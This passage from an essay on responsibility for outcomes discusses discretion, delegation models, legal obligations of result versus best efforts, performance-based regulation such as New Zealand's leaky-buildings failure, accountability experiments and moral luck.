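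One of her examples is a child who trips over. His father reaches out to help, but a stranger could get there a few seconds sooner. If the child is in no real danger, the stranger usually has no good reason to step in, because the father may also be comforting the boy or teaching him something, and may decide it is best to let him get up by himself. A rule that the nearest adult must pick up a fallen child would prevent this. The father's help is partly meant to build trust between them, which requires him to judge when and how to help.

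In an earlier chapter, *Moral Improvisation*, Herman also rejects the idea that an imperfect duty sets a quota, so that someone who has helped often enough may stop. She imagines a man who meets a dozen people with the same need and helps every second one. Helping is never much of a burden to him, and each time he helps he does more than he strictly has to. But if his choices depend on how he feels, he is morally capricious, because he treats a person's need as a reason only when he is in the mood. By contrast, a woman who does little for charity while her children are small, and more when they have grown up, has a reason to do less at first, because she has other obligations.

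Herman's functional argument can also apply to responsibilities for outcomes. She describes a dozen volunteers who want to refurbish a city playground in one weekend and appoint one of the group as manager. The playground has to be safe and attractive, the budget is limited, and several volunteers care a great deal about reusing old materials. The manager needs to be flexible and inventive to balance these demands. But if she ignores what the group values and builds the playground she would like best, she is negligent. She has discretion because the project needs it, so she may use it only for the project.

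Like imperfect duties, responsibilities don't specify a particular action, and they require attention and judgment over time. Luck is not enough to fulfil either properly. In another of Herman's examples, a guest who has promised to bring bread forgets that the bakery closes at six. She arrives at half past, but it has changed its hours and is open until seven. She brings the bread, but she was negligent, much like Goodin's owner whose dog gets fed by chance.

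There are also several differences:

- Ed can finish the dormitory, but nobody can finish helping others. Herman says that there is no amount that would fully discharge such duties.
- The college has a right to its dormitory. Nobody has a right to demand gratitude, which Herman counts as an imperfect duty.
- A contractor who resents the job can still deliver a sound building, but a favour returned grudgingly is not gratitude at all.
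- Other people can do Ed's building work for him, but they cannot pay his debts of gratitude.

The functional and epistemic arguments both defend discretion as a way of getting a better result, but the functional argument can still apply when there is no ignorance to overcome. If an adviser who knew everything told a captain exactly what to do at each moment, the captain could obey without making the ship any less safe. But if the adviser dictated every word that the father said to his son, something would be missing even if the words were perfect, because the boy needs his father's own response. Discretion therefore remains valuable when part of the outcome is that a particular person responds to someone, which is rarely the case with ships and dormitories.

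The functional argument does not explain freedom over choices that don't affect the outcome. If two routes are equally safe, fast and cheap, the captain may take the northern one because she prefers the view. She has this freedom because both routes meet her responsibility and nobody has a reason to forbid either.

### What kind of discretion is this?

The captain's choice between two equally good routes is different from her judgment about which routes are safe, but "discretion" can refer to both. In *The Model of Rules*, Dworkin (1967) distinguished three senses of the word. In one weak sense, a person has discretion when applying her instructions takes judgment. Dworkin's example is a sergeant ordered to take his five most experienced men on patrol, when it is hard to tell which five those are. In another weak sense, a person has discretion when no other official can overrule her decision.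 In the strong sense, she has discretion when the authority that gave her the decision has set no standard for making it, as when the sergeant may take any five men. People may still criticise his choice as stupid or malicious, but they cannot say he disobeyed his orders.

A person with final authority can still be wrong. Christie (1986), in *An Essay on Discretion*, retells the legal scholar Maurice Rosenberg's example of a 1961 American football game. The officials gave Notre Dame a second attempt at a field goal after time had run out, although the rules did not allow it, and Notre Dame won 17–15. Everyone agreed the officials had made a mistake, but nobody could correct it.

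Responsibility for an outcome normally involves discretion in the sense of judgment. The captain has to work out which courses would meet a standard, the safety of the ship. She may also have strong discretion, but only among safe courses that no other obligation rules out. If the northern and southern routes are both safe, and her orders don't limit the choice further, she may take either. If only the northern route is safe, going south would be a mistake.

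Being responsible for an outcome does not automatically give someone final authority over how to achieve it. Ed could be responsible for the dormitory whether the college agrees not to interfere with his choice of suppliers or keeps a veto over it. In either case, Ed's declaring the dormitory finished does not settle whether it is.

According to Reynolds, Dworkin argued in 1963 that generals and businessmen, whose main instruction is to achieve a result, have discretion because only policies such as the pursuit of victory or success limit their decisions. He thought nobody was entitled to a particular decision from them, whereas the judge of a difficult contest has no such discretion because the contestants are entitled to the correct result. His argument is partly right about responsibilities. A government that has told a general to win may not be entitled to an attack on the left flank,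 but it is entitled to a plan with a reasonable chance of winning.

Reynolds objects that Dworkin's strong sense makes discretion look like permission to follow one's private preferences, whereas people usually expect someone with discretion to use his best judgment. Shaw explains that Hart similarly placed discretion between arbitrary choice and the application of a definite rule. No rule gives the person exercising discretion the answer, but she must decide for reasons. On this view, a captain who tosses a coin to choose between a safe route and a dangerous one is not exercising discretion. If she knows that both routes are equally good, she has no reason to prefer either, and tossing a coin does no harm.

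Christie thinks that accountability, not the presence of standards, determines when it makes sense to speak of discretion. He imagines a man who has always told his friends that he will marry someone beautiful, intelligent and rich, but who then marries a woman who is none of these. His friends may think his choice irrational, but they cannot accuse him of abusing his discretion, because he is not accountable to them for it. Ed is accountable to the college, so the college could accuse him of abusing his discretion.

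Christie also makes the stronger but less convincing claim that people who are accountable for their choices have discretion. A captain who must hold a heading of 240 degrees is accountable for how she steers, yet she has almost no discretion. Christie points out that even an official filling in a form can choose between a ballpoint and a fountain pen, but if such a small choice counts as discretion, having discretion means little.

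### What discretion costs

Discretion also has a drawback when the person who has it wants something slightly different from what the person who gave it wants. Economists study this trade-off with a model of delegation that goes back to Bengt Holmström's work in the 1970s and 1980s. In the model, a *principal* wants a good decision, and an *agent* has the information needed to make it but somewhat different preferences. The principal cannot change those preferences by paying for results, and can only decide which choices to allow.

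Suppose the dormitory needs foundations between two and three metres deep, and every depth in this range is equally likely to be right. The right depth depends on the soil, which only Ed can see. The college pays him by the metre, so he always prefers to dig deeper than he should by a fixed amount, *b*. Let *x* be the right depth beyond two metres, so *x* is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The college's loss is the square of the error in metres, so an error of 20 centimetres is four times as bad as an error of 10.

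The college can choose between three arrangements:

- **A fixed instruction.** If the college has to name a depth in advance, its best choice is the middle of the range, 2.5 metres. The average squared error is then 1/12, or about 0.083.
- **Full discretion.** Ed digs to *x* + *b*. His error is always *b*, so the loss is *b*².
- **Capped discretion.** Ed may choose any depth up to 1 − *b* beyond two metres. If *x* is below 1 − 2*b*, the cap does not affect him, and the loss is *b*². If *x* is higher, he digs to the cap. His error then lies anywhere from *b* too deep to *b* too shallow, and the average squared error is *b*²/3. Since this happens in a fraction 2*b* of cases, the average loss overall is (1 − 2*b*)*b*² + 2*b* × *b*²/3, which equals *b*² − (4/3)*b*³. The formula holds for *b* up to 1/2.

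The table gives the college's average loss when Ed would dig 10 centimetres too deep and when he would dig 40 centimetres too deep.

| Arrangement | *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| Full discretion | 0.0100 | 0.1600 |
| Capped discretion | 0.0087 | 0.0747 |

With the smaller bias, the college loses about an eighth as much under full discretion as under a fixed instruction, and a cap at 2.9 metres cuts that loss by 13 per cent. With the larger bias, the college loses almost twice as much under full discretion as under the fixed instruction. A cap at 2.6 metres does slightly better than either, but it leaves Ed very little choice, because he would never want to dig less than 2.4 metres and would dig to the cap in four cases out of five. Full discretion and a fixed instruction are equally good when *b* is about 0.29.

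The college could instead ask Ed for advice and make the decision itself. Wouter Dessein compared this with delegation in a 2002 paper. Ed has a reason to exaggerate, and with a bias of 10 centimetres, the most informative advice the college could believe is whether the right depth is above or below 2.3 metres. Acting on this advice gives an average loss of about 0.031, three times the loss from full discretion. In this version of the model, whenever Ed's advice would be useful, the college would do better to let him decide. Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek (2008) studied more generally which choices a principal should permit. In Ed's case, the best set of permitted choices is the one capped at 1 − *b*.

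The model also quantifies the epistemic argument, since the loss of 1/12 comes from giving an instruction without knowing the soil. If a survey narrowed the possible depths to a range of 20 centimetres, a fixed instruction at the middle of that range would reduce the loss to about 0.003. The college would then do better to give Ed a fixed depth than full discretion, even with his smaller bias.

The model leaves out much that matters morally, because it treats Ed's wish to dig too deep as a fixed fact about him. If he is responsible for giving the college proper foundations at a fair cost, he ought to dig to the right depth however the college pays him, and he wrongs the college if he knowingly digs deeper for the money. If Ed were fully conscientious, *b* would be zero and the college would lose nothing by giving him full discretion.

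The only loss in the model is the error in the depth. If Ed reached exactly the right depth by sending labourers into a trench with unsupported sides, the loss would be zero, even if the trench collapsed and killed one of them. The model therefore cannot represent a rule that restricts Ed's methods regardless of the result. Ed's freedom also has value in the model only through its effect on the foundations, and nobody asks him to explain his decisions afterwards.

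Finally, the model depends on a principal who wants the outcome and can set the terms. A college can set terms for a contractor, and owners can set them for a captain. A small child has more at stake in his parents' decisions than anyone, but he cannot limit their discretion, so any limits have to come from morality, the law or other adults.

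## What limits that choice, and when is it better to prescribe the process?

Other people's rights, the standards of care in a trade or profession, and any terms that came with the assignment limit how a person may secure an outcome. It is sometimes wise to make those terms so detailed that they leave almost nothing to choose.

### Limits on the means

Suppose the owners of a care home make its manager, Ruth, responsible for preventing residents from falling. She could strap every unsteady resident into an armchair from breakfast until bedtime. That would secure the outcome, but it would wrong every resident she tied down. The residents have a right to move about, and they did not give it up when the owners set Ruth a goal.

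The owners could have asked instead for a home in which nobody falls *and nobody is tied down*. This would deal with the armchairs, but it treats the residents' right as one more result for Ruth to produce. If her goal were to minimize the number of people tied down, she ought to strap in one resident whenever that would stop her staff from strapping in three, much as Jim might have to shoot one captive to save the rest. Yet that resident could reasonably object to losing her freedom for the sake of theirs. The philosopher Robert Nozick called such limits *side constraints* in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), because they restrict what a person may do in pursuit of any goal and are not part of the goal. Consequentialists would disagree, but they could still support a strict rule against straps, on the ground that managers who may make exceptions will make too many.

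Professional standards can rule out a method even when the person affected has agreed to it. A resident who is afraid of falling might ask Ruth for a sedative to keep him in his chair. If she has no medical training, she must not give him one, even if she would get the dose right. The philosopher Caroline Whitbeck points out in *Responsibility and Creativity in Engineering* that many engineering codes forbid engineers to accept work beyond their competence, and that an engineer who accepts such work acts unethically for that reason alone.

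Whitbeck thinks the rules of a profession get their moral authority from what the profession is responsible for. Doctors may not abandon a patient without finding a replacement, because the doctor-patient relationship helps the patient heal. Engineers have no such general rule, since they never meet most of the people whose safety depends on them.

These standards become more demanding as a profession learns from accidents. In one of Whitbeck's cases, a heart attack patient was connected to an electrocardiograph plugged into one wall and a heart-pressure catheter plugged into the opposite wall. A janitor in the next room plugged in a vacuum cleaner with a near short circuit, which sent a current through the ground wire and killed the patient. The accident showed that medical devices needed a standard for electrical isolation. An engineer who designs such a device today has to consider how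 it will interact with other equipment. According to Whitbeck, the engineer must also anticipate likely accidents, common misuse and the shortcuts maintenance crews may be tempted to take.

The terms of an assignment can include a budget, a deadline or a required method. Ruth's owners might tell her to spend no more than £20,000 and to leave the historic staircase alone. They can lift these limits, but not limits that come from outside the assignment. Only a resident, or someone entitled to decide for him, can agree to a belt on his wheelchair, so an order from the owners would not make it permissible for Ruth to use one.

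Whitbeck compares a responsibility to a problem in engineering design. An acceptable solution must achieve the desired end, meet the given specifications, be reasonably secure against mishaps and respect background constraints that are often unstated, such as human rights. She also warns teachers against presenting moral problems as a choice between two values, because students then stop looking for a solution that satisfies both. Handrails and lower beds, for example, may let Ruth make the residents safer without restricting them. If no permissible measures would prevent every fall, the owners should ask her for something less, such as doing everything good care allows to prevent falls.

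### Obligations of result and of best efforts

Contract lawyers distinguish these two ways of setting Ruth's task. The UNIDROIT Principles, a model set of rules for international commercial contracts, define an *obligation of result* as a duty to achieve a specified result, and an *obligation of best efforts* as a duty to make the efforts that a reasonable person of the same kind would make in the same circumstances. A haulier who agrees to deliver a piano normally has to deliver it, whereas a barrister who agrees to defend a client only has to make her best efforts. If a contract doesn't make clear which obligation applies, under the Principles the answer depends on the contract's wording, its price, how much risk is normally involved in achieving the result, and how far the other party can influence the performance.

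This distinction differs from the one between duties and responsibilities. The haulier and the barrister both have a goal and considerable freedom in how to pursue it, but the haulier breaks his contract if the piano never arrives, while the barrister can lose the case without breaking hers.

European Union law can divide power between the Union and its members by separating results from methods. Under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (consolidated version; European Union, 2012), a directive binds each member state it addresses "as to the result to be achieved" but leaves it "the choice of form and methods". A regulation is binding in its entirety and applies directly in every member state.

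The choice of form and methods has limits. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a state does not implement a directive properly if it relies on administrative practices that officials can change at will, because people could not be sure of their rights. The required result can also be very detailed. EUR-Lex's *European Union directives* gives the example of the 2003 directive on working time, which limits the working week and sets mandatory rest periods, including at least eleven consecutive hours in every twenty-four. A government can choose how to write this into national law and enforce it, but a factory manager then has a fixed rule about her rosters. The rest requirement is an outcome for the government but part of the process for the manager, so whether an obligation leaves the process open depends on whose obligation it is.

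The International Court of Justice discussed obligations of conduct and of result in a July 2025 advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change. Obligations of conduct are international law's counterpart to obligations of best efforts. A state breaches an obligation of conduct if it fails to use all the means at its disposal to reach the objective, but not if it uses them all and still falls short. It breaches an obligation of result if it does not bring about the result. The Court added that the distinction is not always strict, and that neither type is automatically more demanding.

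Some obligations of result also prescribe the means. Parties to the 1992 climate convention must publish national inventories of their greenhouse gas emissions, using comparable methods that they agree on. The Court classed this as such an obligation. It also held that a state obliged to "adopt national policies" on emissions cannot comply by adopting a policy merely as a formality, because the policy must be able to achieve the required goal.

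The Court found that the Paris Agreement of 2015 limits states' discretion over the successive national climate plans it requires them to prepare. Each plan must be more demanding than the last and reflect the state's highest possible ambition, and the plans taken together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Some states had argued that they could put whatever they liked in their plans. The Court rejected this partly because the treaty's rules on transparency and accountability "would be meaningless if the parties had unfettered discretion".

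Once a state has a plan, it has to act with *due diligence*, which means taking measures reasonably capable of meeting the targets, but it does not have to guarantee that it will meet them. According to the Court, a diligent state passes and enforces laws, actively seeks the scientific information it needs, and uses readily available technology. The standard becomes stricter as the danger becomes more serious and better established, and it is less demanding for a state with few resources.

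Although the opinion is about states and is not binding in itself, the idea of due diligence also applies to individuals. A captain ordered only to arrive safely still fails in her duty if she sails without asking for the ice reports. Her orders let her choose the route, but a careful captain would have asked for the reports before choosing.

### Rules for outcomes and rules for processes

Regulators have to decide how much of the process to prescribe for thousands of people at once. *Regulation or Responsibility?* (Coeckelbergh, 2006) compares two approaches to fire safety on ships. A *prescriptive* rule might require a firewall every six metres. A *goal-setting* rule lets engineers decide where to put firewalls but requires them to show that the ship is safe.

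Prescriptive rules record what people have learned from earlier fires, and an inspector can check with a tape measure whether a ship complies. But the rules may not suit a new ship that differs from the ones the rule-makers had in mind. Coeckelbergh thinks that engineers who are told what to do also tend to concentrate on compliance and stop thinking about safety. Under goal-setting, where the regulator specifies the outcome and leaves the method open, engineers have to think about the risks themselves, but cannot be certain that the regulator will accept their reasoning. Britain's Health and Safety Executive moved towards goal-setting after accidents such as the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform. Oil companies now have to show that they have made risks "as low as reasonably practicable". When the shipping industry had to meet the same standard, it found it hard to know what evidence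 would be enough.

Peter May's *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2004) reviews what researchers expected of performance-based rules, which specify results. Researchers were fairly confident that such rules give firms more flexibility and can lower their costs, but less sure about the costs to government, because performance may be expensive for inspectors to measure. In 2017, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese still thought the case for these rules rested mainly on theory, because researchers had produced little evidence of how they work in practice.

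A known weakness of regulating by outcome is that a firm can pass the test without achieving the test's purpose. Regulators limited emissions from diesel cars but could measure them only under laboratory conditions, so Volkswagen was able to sell millions of cars with software that recognised the official test and reduced pollution only while it was running.

In 2003 Coglianese and David Lazer described a third approach, *management-based* regulation, under which firms must plan and monitor their own processes. They thought it suited cases where firms differ too much for one prescribed method and regulators cannot easily measure the results. May's example is American meat inspection. In 1993 an outbreak of *E. coli* at a restaurant chain killed four children and made about 400 other people ill. Since 1997, meat and poultry plants have had to identify where contamination could enter, set limits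 at each point and monitor them.

Regulators still need to check the processes that firms design for themselves. A ConAgra beef plant had repeated problems from January 2001 until the summer of 2002, but federal inspectors did not act. The company eventually recalled 19 million pounds of meat linked to an *E. coli* outbreak. May reports that many inspectors lacked the training in microbiology to judge whether a plant's system was adequate.

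### New Zealand's leaky buildings

The best-known failure under a performance-based rule began with New Zealand's Building Act 1991. The economist Brent Layton explains in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the government wanted more innovation in a sector that had complained of heavy-handed regulation. From 1993, builders could still follow approved methods, but they could also propose "alternative solutions" and use tests, comparisons or expert advice to show that these met the new code.

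Mediterranean-style houses became popular soon afterwards. They had no eaves, and builders covered the timber frame with a continuous skin, such as stucco or plaster-coated polystyrene, often without a drainage gap behind it. From 1995 they also often used untreated timber. New Zealand is wetter than the Mediterranean, and the wind drives heavy rain into cracks and joints. Water got behind the cladding, could not drain, and rotted the frames.

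Layton cites a 2009 estimate by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers that between 22,000 and 89,000 homes built from 1992 to 2008 were affected. The firm's central forecast was 42,000 homes at a total cost of NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 prices, or about NZ$270,000 a home.

Critics blamed the code. An inquiry under Don Hunn, a former State Services Commissioner, found that builders had gained freedom to design their own solutions without having to guarantee that these worked. In extracts that Andrew Laxon edited for the *New Zealand Herald*, Hunn's report attributes the Act partly to the laissez-faire philosophy of its time. According to May, the report also criticised how the code stated the outcome, for having no objective about providing shelter and saying too little about keeping out moisture.

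May thinks the problem did not start with the decision to specify outcomes. Similar cladding leaked under more prescriptive codes in Vancouver and parts of the United States. But regulators in Vancouver suspended its use until they had updated the code. New Zealand had no comparable response, and its system for checking new methods was weak. Developers could choose between local councils and private certifiers, who competed to approve buildings, and neither could properly judge the new cladding. May concludes that a prescriptive system would probably have had leaky buildings too, but would very likely have dealt with them before they became a crisis.

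Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, also reject the simple explanation. In their account, builders and designers adopted the new cladding and the untreated timber at different times and for different reasons. Each change removed one of the defences that had kept conventional houses dry, and even people who warned about particular changes did not foresee their combined effect. The damage took time to appear, and a builder who saw a leak would probably have replaced the faulty part without suspecting the whole design. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* adds that local authorities ran the system separately, with weak channels for sharing what they learned.

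The comparison with Vancouver is good evidence that a prescriptive code does not prevent leaks by itself. It is weaker evidence about how many New Zealand homes would have leaked under the old code, since places differ in their weather, builders and inspectors. Under that code, New Zealand builders might have needed longer to get approval for each departure from the traditional design, which would have given the first leaks time to appear.

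The cost is also disputed, because the NZ$11.3 billion is the price of repairing the houses, and the net cost of changing the law could be much lower. At 1991 prices, the repairs come to NZ$5.6 billion. Some houses would also have leaked under the old rules, and many repairs came years later, so their cost is lower when discounted to 1991. Zuccollo and Hensen report that Layton, after his adjustments, puts the net cost at roughly NZ$1.4 billion and calculates that a productivity gain of 1.8 per cent a year would have been enough to offset it. His calculation does not show that such a gain occurred, and a national gain would not by itself have compensated the families whose walls were rotting.

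Those families struggled to find anyone to compensate them. Any builder, designer or council that had been negligent was liable for the whole loss, but many building firms had closed by the time the damage appeared. Councils were often the last party left to sue, and the government eventually offered to share repair costs with councils and owners. The Act had specified an outcome, but a 2009 government review found that many designers thought it was the builder's job to meet the code, while many builders thought it was the council's.

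Hunn's inquiry and a parliamentary one both endorsed the performance-based approach, but Parliament made the law somewhat more prescriptive in 2004. Zuccollo and Hensen think this may have made buildings less risky but may also have reduced innovation.

### Experiments on accountability

Psychologists have studied a related question in individuals by telling some people that they will have to justify *how* they reached a judgment (*process accountability*) and others that only the accuracy of the judgment will count (*outcome accountability*). Early results favoured process accountability. In experiments that Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates published in 1996, it improved people's calibration, meaning how closely their stated probabilities matched how often they were right, while outcome accountability did not. In a 1999 review of the wider literature, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock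 concluded that people think most carefully when they expect to answer to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy, is interested in their reasoning and has views they do not know.

Bart de Langhe, Stijn van Osselaer and Berend Wierenga found in 2011 that the advantage of holding people accountable for their process depends on the task. In three studies, participants learned to predict a quantity from several cues. When the cues added up, as if each extra room raised the price of a house by the same amount, those accountable for their process did better than those accountable for the outcome. When the effect of one cue depended on another, they did no better. The researchers argue that having to justify a process makes people better at analysing cues one by one, which does not help when the cues interact.

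Outcome accountability did better in a much longer experiment. Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be accountable for the accuracy of their forecasts (outcome), for how they reached them (process), or for both. The outcome group was more accurate than the process group, and the gap grew over time. But the process group shared more useful knowledge, which helped others who read it. People accountable for both made more accurate forecasts than the process group and shared knowledge better than the outcome group.

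The studies do not necessarily conflict. Over ten months a forecaster can see many questions resolved and correct her mistakes, whereas someone in a short laboratory session has little chance to learn from results. A forecaster can also learn by trial and error more safely than a builder can, because being wrong about an early question harms nobody. The experiments examined the effect of having to justify a process, which is different from having to follow a prescribed one, so they are more useful for deciding how to review people's work than for deciding how detailed their instructions should be.

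### When to prescribe the process

Whether to prescribe the process depends first on whether anyone can measure the outcome. A forecast can be checked on a certain date, but safety is harder to observe because a dangerous plant can run for years without an accident. If one plant has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious accident each year and another has a 1-in-100 chance, the probability of ten years without an accident is 99 per cent at the first and 90 per cent at the second. A clean ten-year record is therefore weak evidence of which plant is safer, and regulators have to look at the process or at early signs of trouble. May describes how the American nuclear regulator began to use indicators such as unplanned reactor shutdowns. Of the regulator's staff who answered a survey, 60 per cent thought the new approach to oversight would reduce safety margins.

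Holding someone responsible for an outcome works less well when the outcome appears late, even if it is easy to measure. A rotted wall is easy to recognise, but in New Zealand the rot often became clear only after the builder's company had gone. People have less reason to worry about a distant result, and they may repeat a mistake many times before its effects appear. Holding builders to the outcome works better if they must also buy insurance or provide a guarantee that will outlast the firm. Otherwise someone has to inspect the work while it is still visible.

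If failure is easy to reverse, people can learn by trying things out, and a prescribed process may only prevent them from finding a better one. But compensation cannot undo a death, so the risk of a fatal failure is a reason to require steps that have prevented such failures before, even when a particular expert might do as well without them.

Prescribing the process also makes sense when the agent knows less than the principal, as when a new care assistant has to lift a frail resident. In New Zealand, neither builders nor officials knew how the new walls would behave, so a detailed code written in 1991 might have prescribed the wrong wall. When nobody knows enough, it is safer to allow a new method in a few buildings and wait for the results before approving it for thousands.

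These considerations often conflict within one job. A surgeon's mistakes can be irreversible, which favours prescription, but she knows far more about surgery than the hospital's managers do. Whitbeck remarks that she knows a surgeon should not leave instruments inside a patient, but would not know what to do even if she could guide the surgeon's hand. A hospital can therefore require its surgical teams to count the instruments before closing the wound, and leave the rest of the operation to the surgeon's judgment.

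Another compromise is to prescribe a standard process but let people use another method if they can show it is at least as good. Maritime regulators call this *equivalence*. It gives inexperienced people a safe method to follow and lets experts improve on it. New Zealand's code also had approved methods and allowed alternative solutions, but it failed largely because too few of the people who approved the alternatives could judge them.

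## Can someone be obliged to secure an outcome they do not fully control?

A captain can choose a safe route, post lookouts and slow down after dark, and still lose her ship to an iceberg that nobody could have detected. However much freedom she has over the process, she never fully controls the outcome. Adams remarks that many people therefore regard the idea of responsibility for outcomes as a scandal. They think a person can be responsible only for doing her best.

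### The objection from luck

One version of the objection is about ability:

1. If a person ought to do something, she can do it. (Philosophers shorten this to "ought implies can".)
2. Whether the ship arrives safely depends partly on things the captain does not control.
3. So she cannot make sure that it arrives safely.
4. So she has no obligation to make sure that it does. At most, she has an obligation to try.

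"Can" has to mean the same thing in steps 1 and 3, and it is hard to find a meaning that makes both true. It might mean having an ability, as when a good pianist can play a sonata even though a string might snap halfway through. In that sense, step 1 is plausible but step 3 is false, because a competent captain with a sound ship can bring it safely to port. If "can" instead means that nothing could stop the captain, step 3 is true, but by step 1 we would have almost no obligations. Nobody would have to return a library book, since a car might hit them on the way, or even try to return it, since a stroke might stop them from trying.

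The other version is about fairness. Suppose two captains sail the same route with equal care on successive nights, and only the second hits a hidden iceberg. If each was obliged to bring her passengers home, the second captain failed to meet her obligation, although she did nothing worse than the first. The complaint rests on the *control principle*, which the philosopher Dana Nelkin formulated from Thomas Nagel's work on moral luck. According to this principle, we may judge people morally only to the extent that what we judge them for depends on factors under their control.

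### Three ways to answer it

Some philosophers keep the obligation but make it conditional on a reasonable chance of success. Young's requirement that the outcome be feasible is one such condition, and it explains why nobody has to row passengers across the Atlantic in a hurricane. But these philosophers have to specify *when* the chance must be reasonable. If the captain needs a good chance only when she sails, she can still fail through bad luck, and the fairness complaint returns. If she needs a good chance throughout the voyage, she stops owing her passengers a safe arrival as soon as the situation looks hopeless, which is when they most want one.

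The condition also has an odd consequence for people with many similar responsibilities. Suppose a 90 per cent chance of success counts as reasonable, and a fleet manager who does her job well gives each of a hundred ships a 99 per cent chance of arriving. She can then have an obligation to the people on each ship to bring it in safely. But if the risks are independent, the chance that all hundred arrive is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so she cannot have an obligation to bring them all in.

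Another answer is that the person owes only due effort, as in the legal obligation of best efforts. A captain who takes proper care has then met her obligation, whatever happens to the ship. This suits a barrister, whose client knows the case may be lost. Adams doubts that it suits most promises. If two people each agree to do half of a job, one person's work may be wasted unless the other half gets done, so each needs to count on the other's result. He calls "I'll do the best I can" "not more than half a promise", because the speaker is warning the listener not to rely on them too heavily.

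Due effort also depends on caring about the result. In Adams's view, a responsible person who tries to prevent a disaster achieves her aim only if the disaster does not happen. A captain who cared only about having made the proper efforts could feel successful as she watched her ship sink. A defender of the due-effort answer could reply that a careful captain's efforts include wanting to arrive. The two views would then require much the same conduct during the voyage. But if the ship sank despite her efforts, the due-effort view would hold that the captain had done everything she owed her passengers, while Adams's view would hold that she had not.

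Adams gives the remaining answer, that the obligation is to secure the outcome but failing to secure it does not imply fault. The second captain failed to meet her obligation, but it would be unfair to blame her for bad luck. It may still be fair to expect her to explain what happened or to help the survivors.

### Adams's four theses

Adams limits his defence to bad outcomes for which the person is not at fault, and he leaves punishment aside. He focuses less on how others should treat someone after a failure than on how she should conduct herself. He supports his view with four theses.

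He holds that it is often right to risk an outcome it would be wrong to choose. A woman who drives her father to hospital reasonably accepts a small chance of hitting a pedestrian, though it would be monstrous to choose to hit one. So bad things can happen even when nobody did anything wrong. But the driver still owns the risk and its result, as Ed the contractor owned the delay to his dormitory.

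Another thesis is that several people can own a risk together, and often should. They can also trade their shares. People are usually paid for what they transfer, but a driver pays an insurer to take on part of her risk. Adams does not think she is buying her way out of punishment, because the policy would not protect her from prosecution for a crime. The policy ensures there is money to treat an injured pedestrian and saves the driver from ruin.

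Adams also holds that an obligation to repair a harm one caused without fault is typically an extension of an earlier responsibility to prevent it. In an example he takes from Honoré, a driver runs over a pedestrian who darts into the road. She is not at fault, but she must stop, call an ambulance and give what help she can. A bystander should probably help too, but the driver's responsibility is clearer and more stringent because she was already responsible for protecting other people from her driving. Adams gives the same explanation for why employers pay for injuries that workers cause themselves through momentary carelessness. Everyone is careless now and then, and it is usually the employer's machinery that makes a small lapse so harmful.

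His last thesis is that responsibility for outcomes gets most of its moral force from people's need to count on one another. For example, a child depends on his parents to feed him, and if they sincerely try but fail, he still goes hungry.

The theses answer the fairness complaint best for people such as Ed and the driver, who chose a risky activity for their own purposes and could insure against some of its results. Their answer is less complete for people who did not choose. A child's need explains why someone must feed him but not who must do it, so the theses still need an account of how people acquire responsibilities. They also do not settle how heavy a burden a blameless person should carry. Adams himself criticises Honoré for comparing responsibility for outcomes to a series of bets, partly because it can be unjust to force someone to make large bets even at fair odds.

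A sceptic could also accept what Adams claims about repair without accepting an obligation to secure the outcome. The driver might have one obligation to drive carefully and another to help anyone she injures, neither of which requires her to ensure that nobody gets hurt. This account fits Ed's case less well. If he had promised only to work carefully and to accept less money for a late building, he would have kept his promise and would have nothing to apologise for. But Adams thinks he does owe an apology, which makes sense only if he owed the college a finished dormitory.

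### How much control each kind of responsibility requires

The control principle is about moral judgment in general. In *Responsibility beyond Control*, Van de Poel and Sand (2023) accept it only for blame and ask separately what control other kinds of responsibility require.

For blame, they start from a distinction John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza drew in 1998. A person has *regulative control* if she could have acted otherwise or brought about a different result. She has *guidance control* over an action if it comes from her own capacity to respond to reasons, even if she had no alternative. Suppose a helmsman sees ice and turns to port, unaware that a device in the steering gear would have turned the ship to port whatever he did. He had guidance control over the turn but no regulative control over the ship's direction.

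To be blameworthy for an outcome, a person must also have acted in a way that the outcome depended on, and this dependence is hard to define. In a case from Gunnar Björnsson, three people who know nothing of one another each pour a dose of a substance into a lake. Two doses are enough to poison it, so the lake would still have been poisoned if any one of them had not poured. On Fischer and Ravizza's test nobody would be responsible, which seems wrong. Van de Poel and Sand consider a weaker test, which requires only that a person's dose would make the difference in some possible situation. All three people meet this test, because each one's dose would make the difference if only one of the others poured. Van de Poel and Sand admit that the test may be too weak, and they leave the exact condition open.

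Their requirements for the different kinds of responsibility are as follows.

| Kind of responsibility | Control it requires |
|---|---|
| Blameworthiness | Guidance control over the action, and an outcome that depends on the action in the right way |
| Accountability | A reasonable suspicion that the person had control |
| Liability | Control over some way of putting things right; philosophers disagree about whether she must also have controlled the harm |
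| Forward-looking responsibility assigned by others | Control over supervisory actions that would secure the outcome in normal circumstances |
| Forward-looking responsibility that she takes on herself | A reasonable belief that she can acquire this control |

Their example of assigned responsibility is the director of a public transport company, who has to see to it that passengers travel safely. She must know at least one workable process for achieving this, and be able to monitor it and intervene when necessary. She can hire qualified drivers, buy safe vehicles and have them inspected. She does not need a second process in case the first becomes impossible, or the ability to prevent every accident that a storm or a terrorist might cause.

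What counts as normal depends on the job. A storm may be exceptional for a city bus company, but anyone who captains a ship in the North Atlantic should be able to bring it through an ordinary winter storm.

Van de Poel and Sand conclude that the director can fully discharge her responsibility even if a terrorist attack injures her passengers. Adams would presumably say that she did nothing wrong but did not achieve what she was responsible for. Van de Poel and Sand rely on Goodin's description of what seeing to an outcome involves, but Goodin offered it as a minimum. It implies that the director must supervise even if the result is good, but leaves open whether supervising is enough when passengers are hurt. Which view is right probably depends on what the director undertook. She has kept the company's promise to its passengers if it was only to take every reasonable precaution, but not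 if it was to get them home unharmed, even though she has an excellent explanation for the failure.

### Taking on a responsibility before having the control

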